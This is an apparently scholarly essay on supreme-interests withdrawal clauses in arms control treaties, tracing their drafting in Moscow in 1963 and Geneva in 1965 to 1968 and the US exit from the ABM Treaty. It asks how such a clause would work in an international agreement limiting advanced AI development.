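# Treaty withdrawal clauses for extraordinary events, and what they would mean for an AI agreement

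## What the withdrawal clause says and how it was drafted

A withdrawal clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave a treaty. Many arms control treaties share one that lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardized its supreme interests. Lawyers often call this a supreme-interests clause. American, British and Soviet negotiators worked out the wording in Moscow in July 1963, for the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Later drafters copied it with small changes, most importantly into the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970.

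Borrowing the clause for an agreement on advanced AI poses a difficulty, because the event that brings a party's duties into force might also give that party a ground for leaving. Suppose that a group of states accept limits on AI development that apply only when AI systems reach a stated level, either of capability or of automation in AI research. A level that an agreement names as the point at which duties begin or tighten is a milestone. Until AI reaches it, each state has a dormant obligation, which is a duty that the state has accepted but that binds it only once a named event occurs. Reaching the milestone would plainly concern the agreement's subject, few people would call it ordinary, and a government could sincerely conclude that it endangers the country, especially if a rival got there first. Whether a party could then use the clause to leave depends first on the wording of a 38-word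 sentence and on what its drafters meant it to cover.

### Article X.1, phrase by phrase

The NPT's version of the clause is Article X.1. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compare it with the 1963 text and show that the drafters adopted the older article and added two requirements. The departing state must notify the United Nations Security Council as well as the other parties, and it must explain its reasons in writing. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both took part in the negotiations, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that these additions turned a loose right into a qualified one.

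The clause introduces the right to withdraw with the words "in exercising its national sovereignty". These impose no condition, so there is nothing to judge. They reflect the Soviet view that a state may always leave a treaty that has come to threaten it, and the Soviet worry that specifying how to withdraw might seem to deny that freedom. Nielsen and Simpson read the sentence as a compromise that states an unconditional right and then attaches conditions to it. Governments have since cited whichever half suited them. At the 2005 NPT review conference, the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right", apparently one that a party could use for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev object that American negotiators had argued otherwise in the 1960s.

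The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the party that wants to leave. Lawyers call such a provision self-judging. *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer's survey of the law and practice of treaty exit, finds this typical of arms control agreements, which generally let the departing state decide whether the facts that permit withdrawal exist. But the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 convention that sets the general rules on making, interpreting and leaving treaties, requires parties to interpret and perform a treaty in good faith. A government that cites an event it does not itself believe to be dangerous has broken that rule, although Article X.1 names nobody who could rule on the matter.

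The clause next requires "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The events must be out of the ordinary and must have something to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. The drafters deliberately left unclear how close that connection has to be. According to Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the treaty Nielsen and Simpson follow, neither superpower thought it desirable to fix the exact boundaries in advance. American officials gave a violation by another party as the leading example, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war, neither of which is a nuclear event on its face. If those qualify, the connection can be fairly loose. Bunn and Timerbaev apply a stricter standard to North Korea, dismissing its complaint about a routine military exercise as neither extraordinary nor nuclear.

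One word is absent. The events need not be unforeseen.

The events must, however, "have jeopardized" the party's interests, and the tense means that both the event and the danger have to exist when the party decides to withdraw. A state does not have to wait for a loss, because to jeopardize something is only to put it at risk. This weakens the restraint, because a government that fears what a rival will build in two years can usually describe the rival's present programme as a present danger. The tense does prevent a state from giving notice merely because something might one day come up.

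The events must jeopardize "the supreme interests of its country", a phrase the treaty does not define. "Supreme" presumably rules out commercial disappointment and diplomatic irritation. During the negotiations Nigeria unsuccessfully proposed the weaker phrase "national interests", which suggests that delegates saw a difference between the two. The withdrawing state again decides for itself whether the condition is met.

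With the notice the clause moves from opinion to things that outsiders can check. The party must write to all the other parties and to the Security Council three months ahead. The notice period is the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and the day its obligations end, and Helfer stresses that the obligations run on in full until that day. A state also stays answerable for breaches that it committed before its exit took effect, so it cannot cheat first and then wash the record clean by leaving. It may revoke the notice at any point before it takes effect. (North Korea later suspended a notice on its last day and revived it ten years afterwards, a manoeuvre that nobody in 1968 seems to have thought about.)

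Finally, the notice must include a written statement of the extraordinary events that the party "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". Like "decides" earlier in the clause, "regards" leaves the judgement to the withdrawing party. Even so, the party needs to have reasons to write down, as the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust pointed out, and other governments can then respond to them.

The two main accounts of the clause seem to disagree about the Security Council's role. Bunn and Timerbaev hold that the statement is there so that the Council and the other parties can measure the reasons against the treaty's standard, and that the Council could act to delay or even prevent a withdrawal that threatens the peace. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may review and judge the grounds but has no veto. Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates the validity of a withdrawal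 under the NPT from the Council's power to give orders under the UN Charter. The Council would have that power even if Article X.1 did not mention the Council. The article adds early warning and a written statement of reasons. The Council can use its Charter power only if at least nine members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against, so a withdrawing state with the support of one permanent member has little to fear from it.

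### The other lawful ways out

A supreme-interests clause is one of several ways to leave a treaty. Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may withdraw only as the treaty itself or the Convention provides. The Convention entered into force in January 1980, after the treaties of 1963 and 1968 were concluded, so its rules apply to those treaties only to the extent that they restate customary law. Helfer calls it an open question whether the rules on exit do so. The Convention would apply directly to an AI agreement concluded now between its parties.

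Article 54 covers the ordinary cases, in which a party may leave as the treaty's terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Unanimous consent is only a theoretical possibility in a treaty with more than 180 members.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave. A state can rebut the presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and must then give twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, one of the Convention's rapporteurs, listed treaties by whether they imply such a right, and he put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. Helfer reports that the lists divided the drafters, who settled for the vaguer reference to a treaty's nature. The presumption has had some effect in practice. When North Korea tried in 1997 to renounce the International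 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Human Rights Committee answered that no party could leave it. North Korea seems to have dropped the attempt, and three years later it submitted an overdue report to the committee. Drafters who want an AI agreement to be hard to leave might therefore consider omitting an exit clause, though a government that objects could refuse to sign.

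Article 60 covers material breach, which means a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured party may end it. If it has many, the other parties can end it by unanimous agreement, but a single state may only suspend it. Normally that state may do so only towards the violator, and only if the breach specially affects it. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it would when one member of a disarmament treaty secretly arms, any other party may suspend its own duties altogether, but it remains a party. Under a supreme-interests clause, by contrast, a state can respond to another member's cheating by withdrawing permanently, on its own assessment.

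The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62, which is the comparison that matters for the AI puzzle. A party may invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the party's consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. A milestone written into an agreement fails the first test because the parties foresaw it. The supreme-interests clause does not require that the event be unforeseen. The 1963 negotiating record weighs against reading that requirement into the word "extraordinary" on the theory that an event the parties planned for cannot be extraordinary.

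### Moscow, July 1963

The American and British delegations arrived in Moscow with a text that was almost a year old, the United Kingdom and United States' *Draft treaty* (1962). Its withdrawal article named the events that would justify leaving, but almost none of it survived the ten days of talks. Shaker counted three grounds in the discussions. A party might leave if another party failed to meet its obligations, or if a non-party, meaning a state that had not joined the treaty, carried out explosions that could endanger the party's security. It might also leave after explosions that nobody could attribute, if they would have violated the treaty had a party set them off, or might have endangered its security had a non-party done so. The draft also let a party considering withdrawal call a conference of all the members to "assess the significance of the situation", as Bunn and Timerbaev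 report.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no withdrawal clause. He told the meeting of 17 July that any state could have hypothetical situations in mind, but asked why the treaty should "relish this possibility", which would make a bad impression on the public. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, sympathized and agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But as a lawyer, he thought that if the parties already had such circumstances in mind, they had better write them down, and that without a notice requirement a party might leave overnight. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that he had demanded a formula broad enough to cover American concerns, "particularly testing by China". The formula had to cover the first tests by which China would become a nuclear power, but did not have to name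 China.

Gromyko, for his part, was worried about France, and said the Soviet government would examine the situation if France stayed out of the treaty and kept testing.

So the United States wanted the clause in case a rival outside the treaty crossed a known technical threshold, and the negotiators expected that to happen. China tested above ground the following year. If this was the model case of an extraordinary event, "extraordinary" cannot mean "unexpected". The parallel with an AI milestone is close but incomplete. The delegates in Moscow discussed a Chinese bomb among themselves and kept it out of the text, whereas an AI agreement of the kind described above would name the milestone and make it the start of the parties' duties. Arguably, a state that has agreed in writing what it will do when an event occurs has given up the right to treat that event as a reason for leaving. Nothing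 in the 1963 record supports or contradicts that argument.

The Americans sought a tighter clause than the one they got. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher set out a text they had just handed to the Soviet side. A party could reconsider its position if another party had failed to observe the treaty, or if any other state had done what the treaty forbade its members to do. It would have to consult the other parties first and give at least 60 days' notice, and it could give that notice only between 60 and 120 days after the event. A state therefore could not have left the treaty until about four months after the explosion it complained of, and if it gave no notice within those four months, it could no longer use that explosion as a ground for withdrawal.

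On 18 July Gromyko asked whether the Americans could now do without the clause. According to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman replied that Washington thought it "absolutely essential" for getting the treaty through the Senate, where he needed 67 votes. Without it, he said, senators would attach a reservation that the Soviet Union would like even less. He was willing to call it a "duration" clause if the word "withdrawal" was unpleasant. Gromyko then read out a Soviet version, which left out any mention of violators and referred to "extraordinary circumstances".

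Washington disliked it at once. Harriman said the next day that such circumstances "might be almost anything". He proposed replacing them with a nuclear explosion in one of the forbidden environments, and adding a time limit so that no party could justify withdrawing by citing a nuclear event in the distant past. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he hinted that the talks might break down over this point. Hailsham asked whether the Soviet side would object to any definition in terms of a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" said Gromyko. He said broader language was better, and that it would cover explosions and "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to".

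That remark shows that the general words began as a polite substitute for a specific event. Gromyko's explanation in the American telegrams is that it is wrong to point a finger at possible violators. Timerbaev later gave a more specific reason, that Gromyko wanted to avoid any hint to China that the three powers were planning around its future actions. The two explanations are compatible, and a Soviet minister on bad terms with Beijing would hardly have given the second one to an American.

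Washington told the delegation to hold its position. Rusk, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, called the Soviet wording a "totally illusory arrangement" because any party could cancel it on 90 days' notice for any reason. His telegram also contains the best short statement of the American theory, which is that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but has the right to do so only if another party has violated the treaty, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal. On this theory, a withdrawal clause takes nothing away from sovereignty and lets states leave without breaking their word. Gromyko thought the right to withdraw existed whether or not the treaty stated it. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, adopted six years later, was closer to Rusk's view.

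Small changes in wording resolved the disagreement. On 20 July, Gromyko offered to tie the circumstances to "the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Senior officials met in Washington the next day and discussed the trouble they expected in Congress. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) records that John McCone, the director of central intelligence, was content with a clause linked to the treaty's content and with 60 to 90 days' notice. On 22 July, Harriman suggested that the two sides could settle their remaining difference by agreeing on a new English translation and leaving the Russian text unchanged. "Contents" became "subject matter", and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events". The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that everyone accepted this.

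The change from "circumstances" to "events" probably did not make the English text narrower than the Russian, even though an event has a date and a circumstance may simply persist. The Russian words did not change, and under the Vienna Convention the terms of a treaty in several languages are presumed to mean the same in each. To get the clause, the Americans had also reluctantly given up an article that would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. In the exchange they lost the named grounds, the duty to consult and the time limit. A party to the 1963 treaty, or to any treaty that copies its wording, may in principle cite an event that is many years old.

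In a discussion with his advisers before the treaty was signed, President Kennedy decided that the United States would not leave because China announced that it refused to join, but would reconsider if the Chinese appeared to be "actually about to test a weapon", in the words of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. That is a little earlier than the clause's words "have jeopardized" seem to allow, although reconsidering is not the same as giving notice. In October 1964 China exploded its first device, the event the clause had been modelled on. None of the three original parties left, including the United States, which had nearly broken off the talks over the need to provide for such an event. France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China for some years after that, and the National Security Archive dates the general acceptance of the ban among the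 nuclear states to 1980.

### Geneva, 1965 to 1968

The NPT was negotiated mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans proposed a withdrawal clause, again arguing that the Senate needed one, and the Soviet side repeated its objection that none was necessary. Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why senators needed the clause, and the record they draw on contains no reason in the case of the NPT. For the test ban, the clear reason was that some senators might insist that the United States be free to resume testing if China began. The Americans may have kept the clause for the NPT out of habit.

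West Germany and Italy had weightier concerns. They were being asked to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely, under a treaty that set no date for the existing nuclear powers to disarm, while they depended on an alliance that might not last. They also wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European or NATO nuclear force. The co-chairmen partly met these concerns by putting off the decision on the treaty's duration for 25 years, adding a conference to review how the treaty was working, and including the withdrawal clause. The clause kept the vague wording that had served in 1963 to avoid offending China, and it left the judgement to the departing state. Both governments could therefore tell themselves that the end of NATO would release them from the treaty, and Rusk's remarks encouraged them to.

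Countries without nuclear weapons disagreed about whether the withdrawal clause should be narrower or broader. Egypt wanted it narrower. Its delegate said that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power" and should depend on a breach of the treaty, a failure to apply it, or the supply of nuclear weapons by one state to another. Bunn and Timerbaev count this as support for the American and Soviet wording. Their reading is hard to follow, because Egypt spoke in March 1966, well over a year before the superpowers put forward their identical drafts of August 1967, and the words "if it decides" give the departing party the discretion that Egypt wanted to deny it.

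Burma proposed an amendment that would also let a state withdraw if the nuclear powers failed to carry out the treaty's disarmament article in good faith. The amendment was not adopted, but several non-nuclear states thought it unnecessary because blatant disregard of the promise to disarm might itself become an extraordinary event.

The proposals from Brazil and Nigeria bear most directly on AI. Brazil proposed letting a party withdraw if it decided that circumstances "have arisen or may arise" which "may affect" its supreme interest. Under this looser wording, ordinary circumstances would be enough, they could lie in the future, and their effect would only have to be possible. The language had a precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American nuclear-free-zone treaty of 1967, which lets a party denounce it over circumstances that have arisen or may arise. The delegates in Geneva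 therefore already had an example of a forward-looking clause.

Nigeria first proposed that a party could leave if others were frustrating the treaty's aims, if some state's failure to join endangered the "existing or potential balance of power" in the region, or because of any other extraordinary event. Canada objected that this would slow ratification, since governments would wait to see what their neighbours did. In March 1968 Nigeria proposed a shorter amendment. It would have allowed withdrawal not only for extraordinary events but also for "important international developments" that had jeopardized a country's national interests or were "likely to jeopardize" them.

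The drafters adopted none of this wording, so the final text has neither "may arise" nor "likely to jeopardize". The Vienna Convention allows a reader to use a treaty's preparatory work to confirm what its words ordinarily mean. There is therefore a respectable argument that an NPT-style clause does not permit withdrawal over an anticipated danger, because other states asked for exactly that and did not get it. It is unclear how strong this argument is. Bunn and Timerbaev report that Brazil found little support, but the co-chairmen had agreed on a text between themselves and may have rejected amendments simply to avoid changing it. Nobody seems to have explained at the time what was wrong with a forward-looking ground in particular.

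The last dispute was over how a state should give notice of withdrawal. Brazil thought it should notify only the three governments acting as the treaty's depositaries. It saw no role for the Security Council, some of whose members might not be parties to the treaty. Romania proposed deleting the required statement of events, arguing that the withdrawing government should decide what its notice contained. The American delegate replied in February 1968 that a situation that could affect international peace should come before the Council. The Soviet delegation gave a fuller reply a few weeks later. It said that the other parties should hear the reasons only from the withdrawing state, and that the Council would do its work better with that account. This was a marked change for a delegation that had at first wanted no withdrawal clause. Shaker concluded that the two additions, notice to the Council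 and the statement of events, put "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" without changing the basic right to withdraw.

Nielsen and Simpson note that in all these debates the delegates argued about cheating by members and dangerous acts by outsiders, but gave little thought to a member that would leave when neither had happened. An AI milestone might create such a case, because a party in good standing could reach it openly, or several parties could reach it at about the same time, with no violation and no outsider involved.

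### The clause in later treaties

Most treaties require much less than this from a state that wants to leave. Helfer describes the usual notice as a stylized letter of two or three paragraphs, with a date and no reasons. He also reports a study of 142 international agreements, which found that 60 per cent had some kind of exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Exit is uncommon but not extremely rare. Between 1945 and 2004, states left multilateral treaties 1,546 times, and only 191 of the 5,416 treaties counted had lost a member this way.

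The treaties in the table below all keep the core of the 1963 sentence, including the self-judging "decides" and the backward-looking "have jeopardized". They differ in the procedure around it. Only the 1963 treaty does not require a statement of events. (Bunn and Timerbaev write at one point that it does and later that it does not, and the treaty text supports the later passage.) The two-party treaties, the ABM Treaty (which limited United States and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles) and START (which cut their long-range nuclear forces), leave out the Security Council. Notice periods have tended to lengthen, with the Chemical Weapons Convention as an exception. The longest is twelve months, in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and a state that is in an armed conflict when that period ends remains a party until the conflict is over. No other treaty in the table can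 hold a state in after its notice has expired.

| Treaty and year of signature | Article | Notice period | Who must receive the notice | Statement of events required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | IV | Three months | All other parties | No |
| NPT, 1968 | X.1 | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | XIII.2 | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
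| ABM Treaty, 1972 | XV.2 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| START, 1991 | XVII.3 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | XVI.2 | 90 days | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 (not in force) | IX.2 and IX.3 | Six months | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
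| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 17.2 and 17.3 | Twelve months, longer during an armed conflict | The depositary | Yes |

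## The United States leaves the ABM Treaty, 2001 to 2002

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice under a supreme-interests clause that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty was a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted missile defences. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, notes that this happened before North Korea became the first state to leave a modern multilateral arms control agreement under such a clause. The American case is relevant to an AI agreement because the United States wanted to build the defences that the treaty restricted.

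### What the treaty restricted

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It was based on the theory that neither country would attack if it knew the other could destroy it in return. A missile defense covering a whole country would make that retaliation less certain, and the other side would probably respond by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each side to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*). A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States built its own in North Dakota and dismantled it within a few months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*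 (2002).

The treaty also restricted development and testing. Article V forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VI forbade them to give other weapons, such as air-defence missiles, the ability to stop a long-range missile, or to test them "in an ABM mode". The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes an April 1972 statement by the American delegation on how it understood that phrase. Under its interpretation, a radar would count as tested in this way if, for instance, it took measurements of a cooperative target re-entering the atmosphere on the path of a long-range missile. A country that tracked such a target with a warship's air-defence radar could therefore have breached the treaty.

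Both sides could still develop and test fixed, land-based interceptors at agreed test ranges. The Congressional Research Service judged that the rules on upgrading and testing other weapons were among the strongest constraints on the Bush administration's planned missile defences.

A ban on testing becomes a greater burden as the technology gets closer to working. While a country has nothing to test, the ban doesn't hold it back, and the country gets the same promise from its rival in return. Once its engineers have a radar or an interceptor ready to test, the ban delays their work.

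The drafters agreed that if new technology produced systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss specific limits in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the treaty created, and adopt them as amendments. The Commission could also consider changes in the strategic situation, and the parties were to review the treaty every five years. A party that wanted looser limits needed the other's consent to get them through any of these channels, but it could leave the treaty without that consent.

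Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but included a supreme-interests clause, which required a withdrawing party to give the other six months' notice and a statement of the events behind its decision. In its letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the U.S. Department of State (1972) described this type of clause as standard since the war.

### A ground named in advance and never used

The ABM Treaty came with an Interim Agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, and the United States wanted fuller limits to follow. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet side that if the two countries did not agree on those limits within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized", and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. He said the warning was meant to prevent that situation.

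The Soviet Union did not agree to this statement, and the Americans recorded it as unilateral. They had little need for Soviet consent, since the clause leaves the judgement to the withdrawing party. The United States used the statement to signal how it might use that discretion. The statement also set a deadline, which made a failure to reach agreement an event, something the clause does not do by itself.

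The five years ended in 1977 with no agreement on offensive arms. That autumn, in their first review of the ABM Treaty, the two governments agreed that it had operated effectively, still served their national security and needed no amendment. They did not sign the next treaty on offensive arms, SALT II, until 1979, and it never entered into force. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another quarter of a century, and when it left it did not cite the lack of offensive limits. It probably did not want to leave in 1977, because it had already dismantled the one missile defence the treaty allowed it. Smith's warning had given the United States an option to withdraw, but it had no use for that option until it again wanted to build something the treaty prohibited.

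### The decision of 2001

In a speech at the Citadel military college in September 1999, George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, proposed getting rid of the treaty, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*. As president, he said in early May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September, that the treaty "enshrines the past". He also said that no treaty that kept the United States from "pursuing promising technology" to defend itself was in the country's interests.

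Bush's lawyers had several possible legal grounds for leaving the treaty. Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, interpreted the May speech as preparation for arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. That argument would have been difficult to make, because the general rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a commission to deal with changes in the strategic situation. Some members of Congress thought that the treaty had ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The international lawyer Rein Müllerson (2001), in *The ABM Treaty*, replied that this misread elementary rules on how states inherit treaties. Withdrawing under Article XV was easier, and in August John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of arms control, indicated that the United States might do so if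 Russia did not agree to changes within months.

US officials seem to have disagreed mainly about timing. Russian Life lists Secretary of State Colin Powell among those who questioned the decision when the United States needed Russia and others in a coalition against terrorism. It is unclear how hard he pressed the point.

The talks with Russia that autumn were about testing. In Shanghai on 21 October, President Putin offered to let the United States carry out missile tests for a fixed period, with Russian observers and some degree of Russian approval, which the Americans found unacceptable. In Moscow in early November, Putin refused to give the United States a free hand, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told him that this left it no choice but to withdraw. On 12 November Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that the United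 States would leave unless it had complete latitude. When Ivanov asked how likely she thought Russia was to accept such a deal, she said she thought it was a good deal for Russia.

Putin's offer would probably have allowed the next round of tests to go ahead without anyone leaving the treaty. But Russia could limit that permission or decline to renew it, so it was of little use to a government planning a programme of many years, especially one that could free itself completely on six months' notice. The exit clause therefore affected the talks before anybody used it, because Russia could offer Washington nothing better than withdrawal, short of giving up the limits altogether.

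### The notes and Putin's reply

On 13 December the United States sent identical diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The last three had signed a 1997 memorandum that would have made them parties to the treaty, but the Senate never approved it. Only one of the five paragraphs in the text, published in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), contains the statement of events. The United States wrote that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were "actively seeking" them. It wrote that some were clearly prepared to use such weapons against the United States, as had "recently" been demonstrated, and that a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones. It said that these events posed a direct threat, and that it had therefore concluded that it "must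 develop, test, and deploy" missile defences for its own territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

President Bush (2001) said in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from future attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

Putin responded the same day, calling the decision a mistake but no surprise (Putin 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). He said with "full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had the means to penetrate missile defences. He also disclosed that the United States had repeatedly proposed a joint withdrawal and that he had refused. He acknowledged the right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and did not dispute that such circumstances existed.

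The treaty did not require anyone to notify the United Nations, but Russia's ambassador sent Putin's statement to the Secretary-General (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He asked only that it be circulated as a document of the General Assembly. Washington welcomed the statement and agreed that the US decision to withdraw posed no threat to Russia. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

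### Did the events meet the standard?

The spread of long-range missiles to more states, which the notes cited, is plainly related to a treaty on defences against such missiles. Terrorism is harder to connect to the treaty. The notes did not identify the recent demonstration, but if it was the 11 September attacks, the attackers used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped.

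It is also difficult to identify an event in the United States' justification. The United States named no country and no missile test, and the only starting date it gave for the spread of weapons was 1972. It described a trend of almost thirty years, much of which the negotiators could have predicted, since their governments had signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only four years earlier. A defender of the withdrawal could reply that the clause does not require surprise, that it refers to events in the plural, and that many small developments can add up to an extraordinary situation. These replies have some merit, but if a government can count three decades of developments together, it can invoke the clause at almost any time.

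The treaty's words "have jeopardized" require that the danger already exist, and the notes are ambiguous about whether it did. They report that states "are developing" missiles and that others are seeking weapons, then assert that this jeopardizes American interests now. Their last paragraph returns to the treaty's tense. Bush spoke of future attacks. Christol (2002), in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration*, wrote that it "remains to be fully proven" that the rogue states had the technical capacity or the will to attack, though he still favoured a policy of caution.

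The administration's case is stronger given how long a missile defence takes to build. A country that starts building only once a hostile state has a working missile will be undefended for years, so on this view the hostile state's missile programme is itself a present danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify leaving almost any treaty that restricts a technology that takes years to build.

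One paragraph of the notes recalled that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. This does not fit the clause, because better relations with Russia cannot have jeopardized anyone's supreme interests. These changes may mean that the treaty had lost its purpose, and Müllerson had some sympathy with that view. He wrote that mutual assured destruction had rested on two hostile ideologies as well as two arsenals, and he asked why the United States and Russia should remain able to destroy each other.

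Bush's complaint that the treaty hindered the development of missile defences has a similar weakness. The treaty was meant to hinder that development, so the complaint was as true in 1972 as in 2001, but by 2001 his government wanted the defences.

Most of the public argument was about whether missile defence was wise, and little of it was about the withdrawal clause. Christol reports that Senator Jesse Helms defended the exit by arguing that deterrence does not work against unpredictable tyrants and terrorists, or against an accidental launch. Senator Joseph Biden called missile defence a waste of money that would draw China into an arms race, and said that an enemy had simpler ways to deliver a warhead. Senator Carl Levin also expected an arms race, with each side building both offensive and defensive weapons. Whichever senators were right about missile defence, that would not settle whether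 the United States had met the conditions of Article XV.

Lawyers did discuss the conditions, in replies that the American Society of International Law published with Kirgis's article. Kirgis thought the clause appeared to be self-judging, and noted that the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating the decision. André de Hoogh, of the University of Groningen, replied that other states could still dispute an announcement, and that the International Court of Justice could rule on whether the events qualified if it had jurisdiction. He conceded that jurisdiction would be hard to establish, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's authority. David Sloss, who had served in the executive branch, answered de Hoogh that whether a country's supreme interests are in jeopardy is a political question, which no court could decide. Cédric van Assche, in Brussels, distinguished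 two questions that the others had treated as one. He wrote that a court might have to accept a state's view of its own interests, but that whether extraordinary events have occurred is a matter of fact.

Van Assche's distinction is the most useful of these, but it would probably not have helped Russia much. Other countries' missile programmes did exist, so a court would have been left to decide what "extraordinary" meant. Müllerson regarded an impartial tribunal as hypothetical, because treaties between the superpowers did not provide for one and, in his view, could not.

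Russia did not pursue the matter. Kirgis had warned in December 2001 that in that case other countries might treat the American grounds for withdrawal as a precedent for leaving treaties with similar clauses.

### Kucinich v. Bush

The one court case over the withdrawal concerned whether the president could take the United States out of a treaty without Congress. Thirty-two members of the House, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued on 11 June 2002, two days before the exit took effect. They argued that treaties are part of the supreme law of the land under the American constitution, so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. The government replied that the courts should not hear the case, and that the president had the power anyway.

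Bates dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on 30 December 2002 without deciding who was right. He held first that the members had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. Any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1997 that individual members could not sue over such a loss. These members had also lost in the House. Kucinich offered a resolution on 6 June asking the president to seek Congress's approval, but the Speaker ruled that the House could not take it up, and the House voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against that ruling. Bates pointed out that Congress could resist in other ways, such as by refusing money for missile defence or prohibiting its deployment by law.

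Second, he held that ending a treaty was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. He relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about a defence treaty with Taiwan, although he acknowledged that only four of the nine justices had taken that position. He also gave some weight to the fact that Russia had known of the decision since December and might have acted on it, and to the need for other governments to be able to rely on what the United States told them about its treaties.

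The members decided in January 2003 not to appeal, the Arms Control Association reported. In the Senate, Russell Feingold tried and failed to open a debate on the withdrawal in early June 2002, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. Congress as a body took no position during the six months of notice or the six months after. Nobody in the case asked the judge to decide whether the events were extraordinary. As a result, "if it decides" in Article XV came to mean, for the United States, a decision by the president that no court reviewed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the underlying constitutional question remained open.

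### The Russian ground in START II

Russia had warned in writing that it might withdraw from START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, if the United States left the ABM Treaty. When the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, approved START II on 14 April 2000, it included in the ratification law a list of extraordinary events that would give Russia the right to withdraw. Russian Life reproduces part of the text, which lists American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or violation of it. Putin repeated the link in March 2001, comparing the ABM Treaty to an axle to which other security agreements were attached.

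This ground was far more precise than anything in the American notes. It was a dated, public act entirely in the other party's control, so no one could later claim that it was only a trend. The Russian list, like Smith's statement of 1972, came from one side only, whereas the treaty on conventional forces in Europe names a ground in its own text. Both the list and the statement were attempts to deter the other government from acting, and neither worked.

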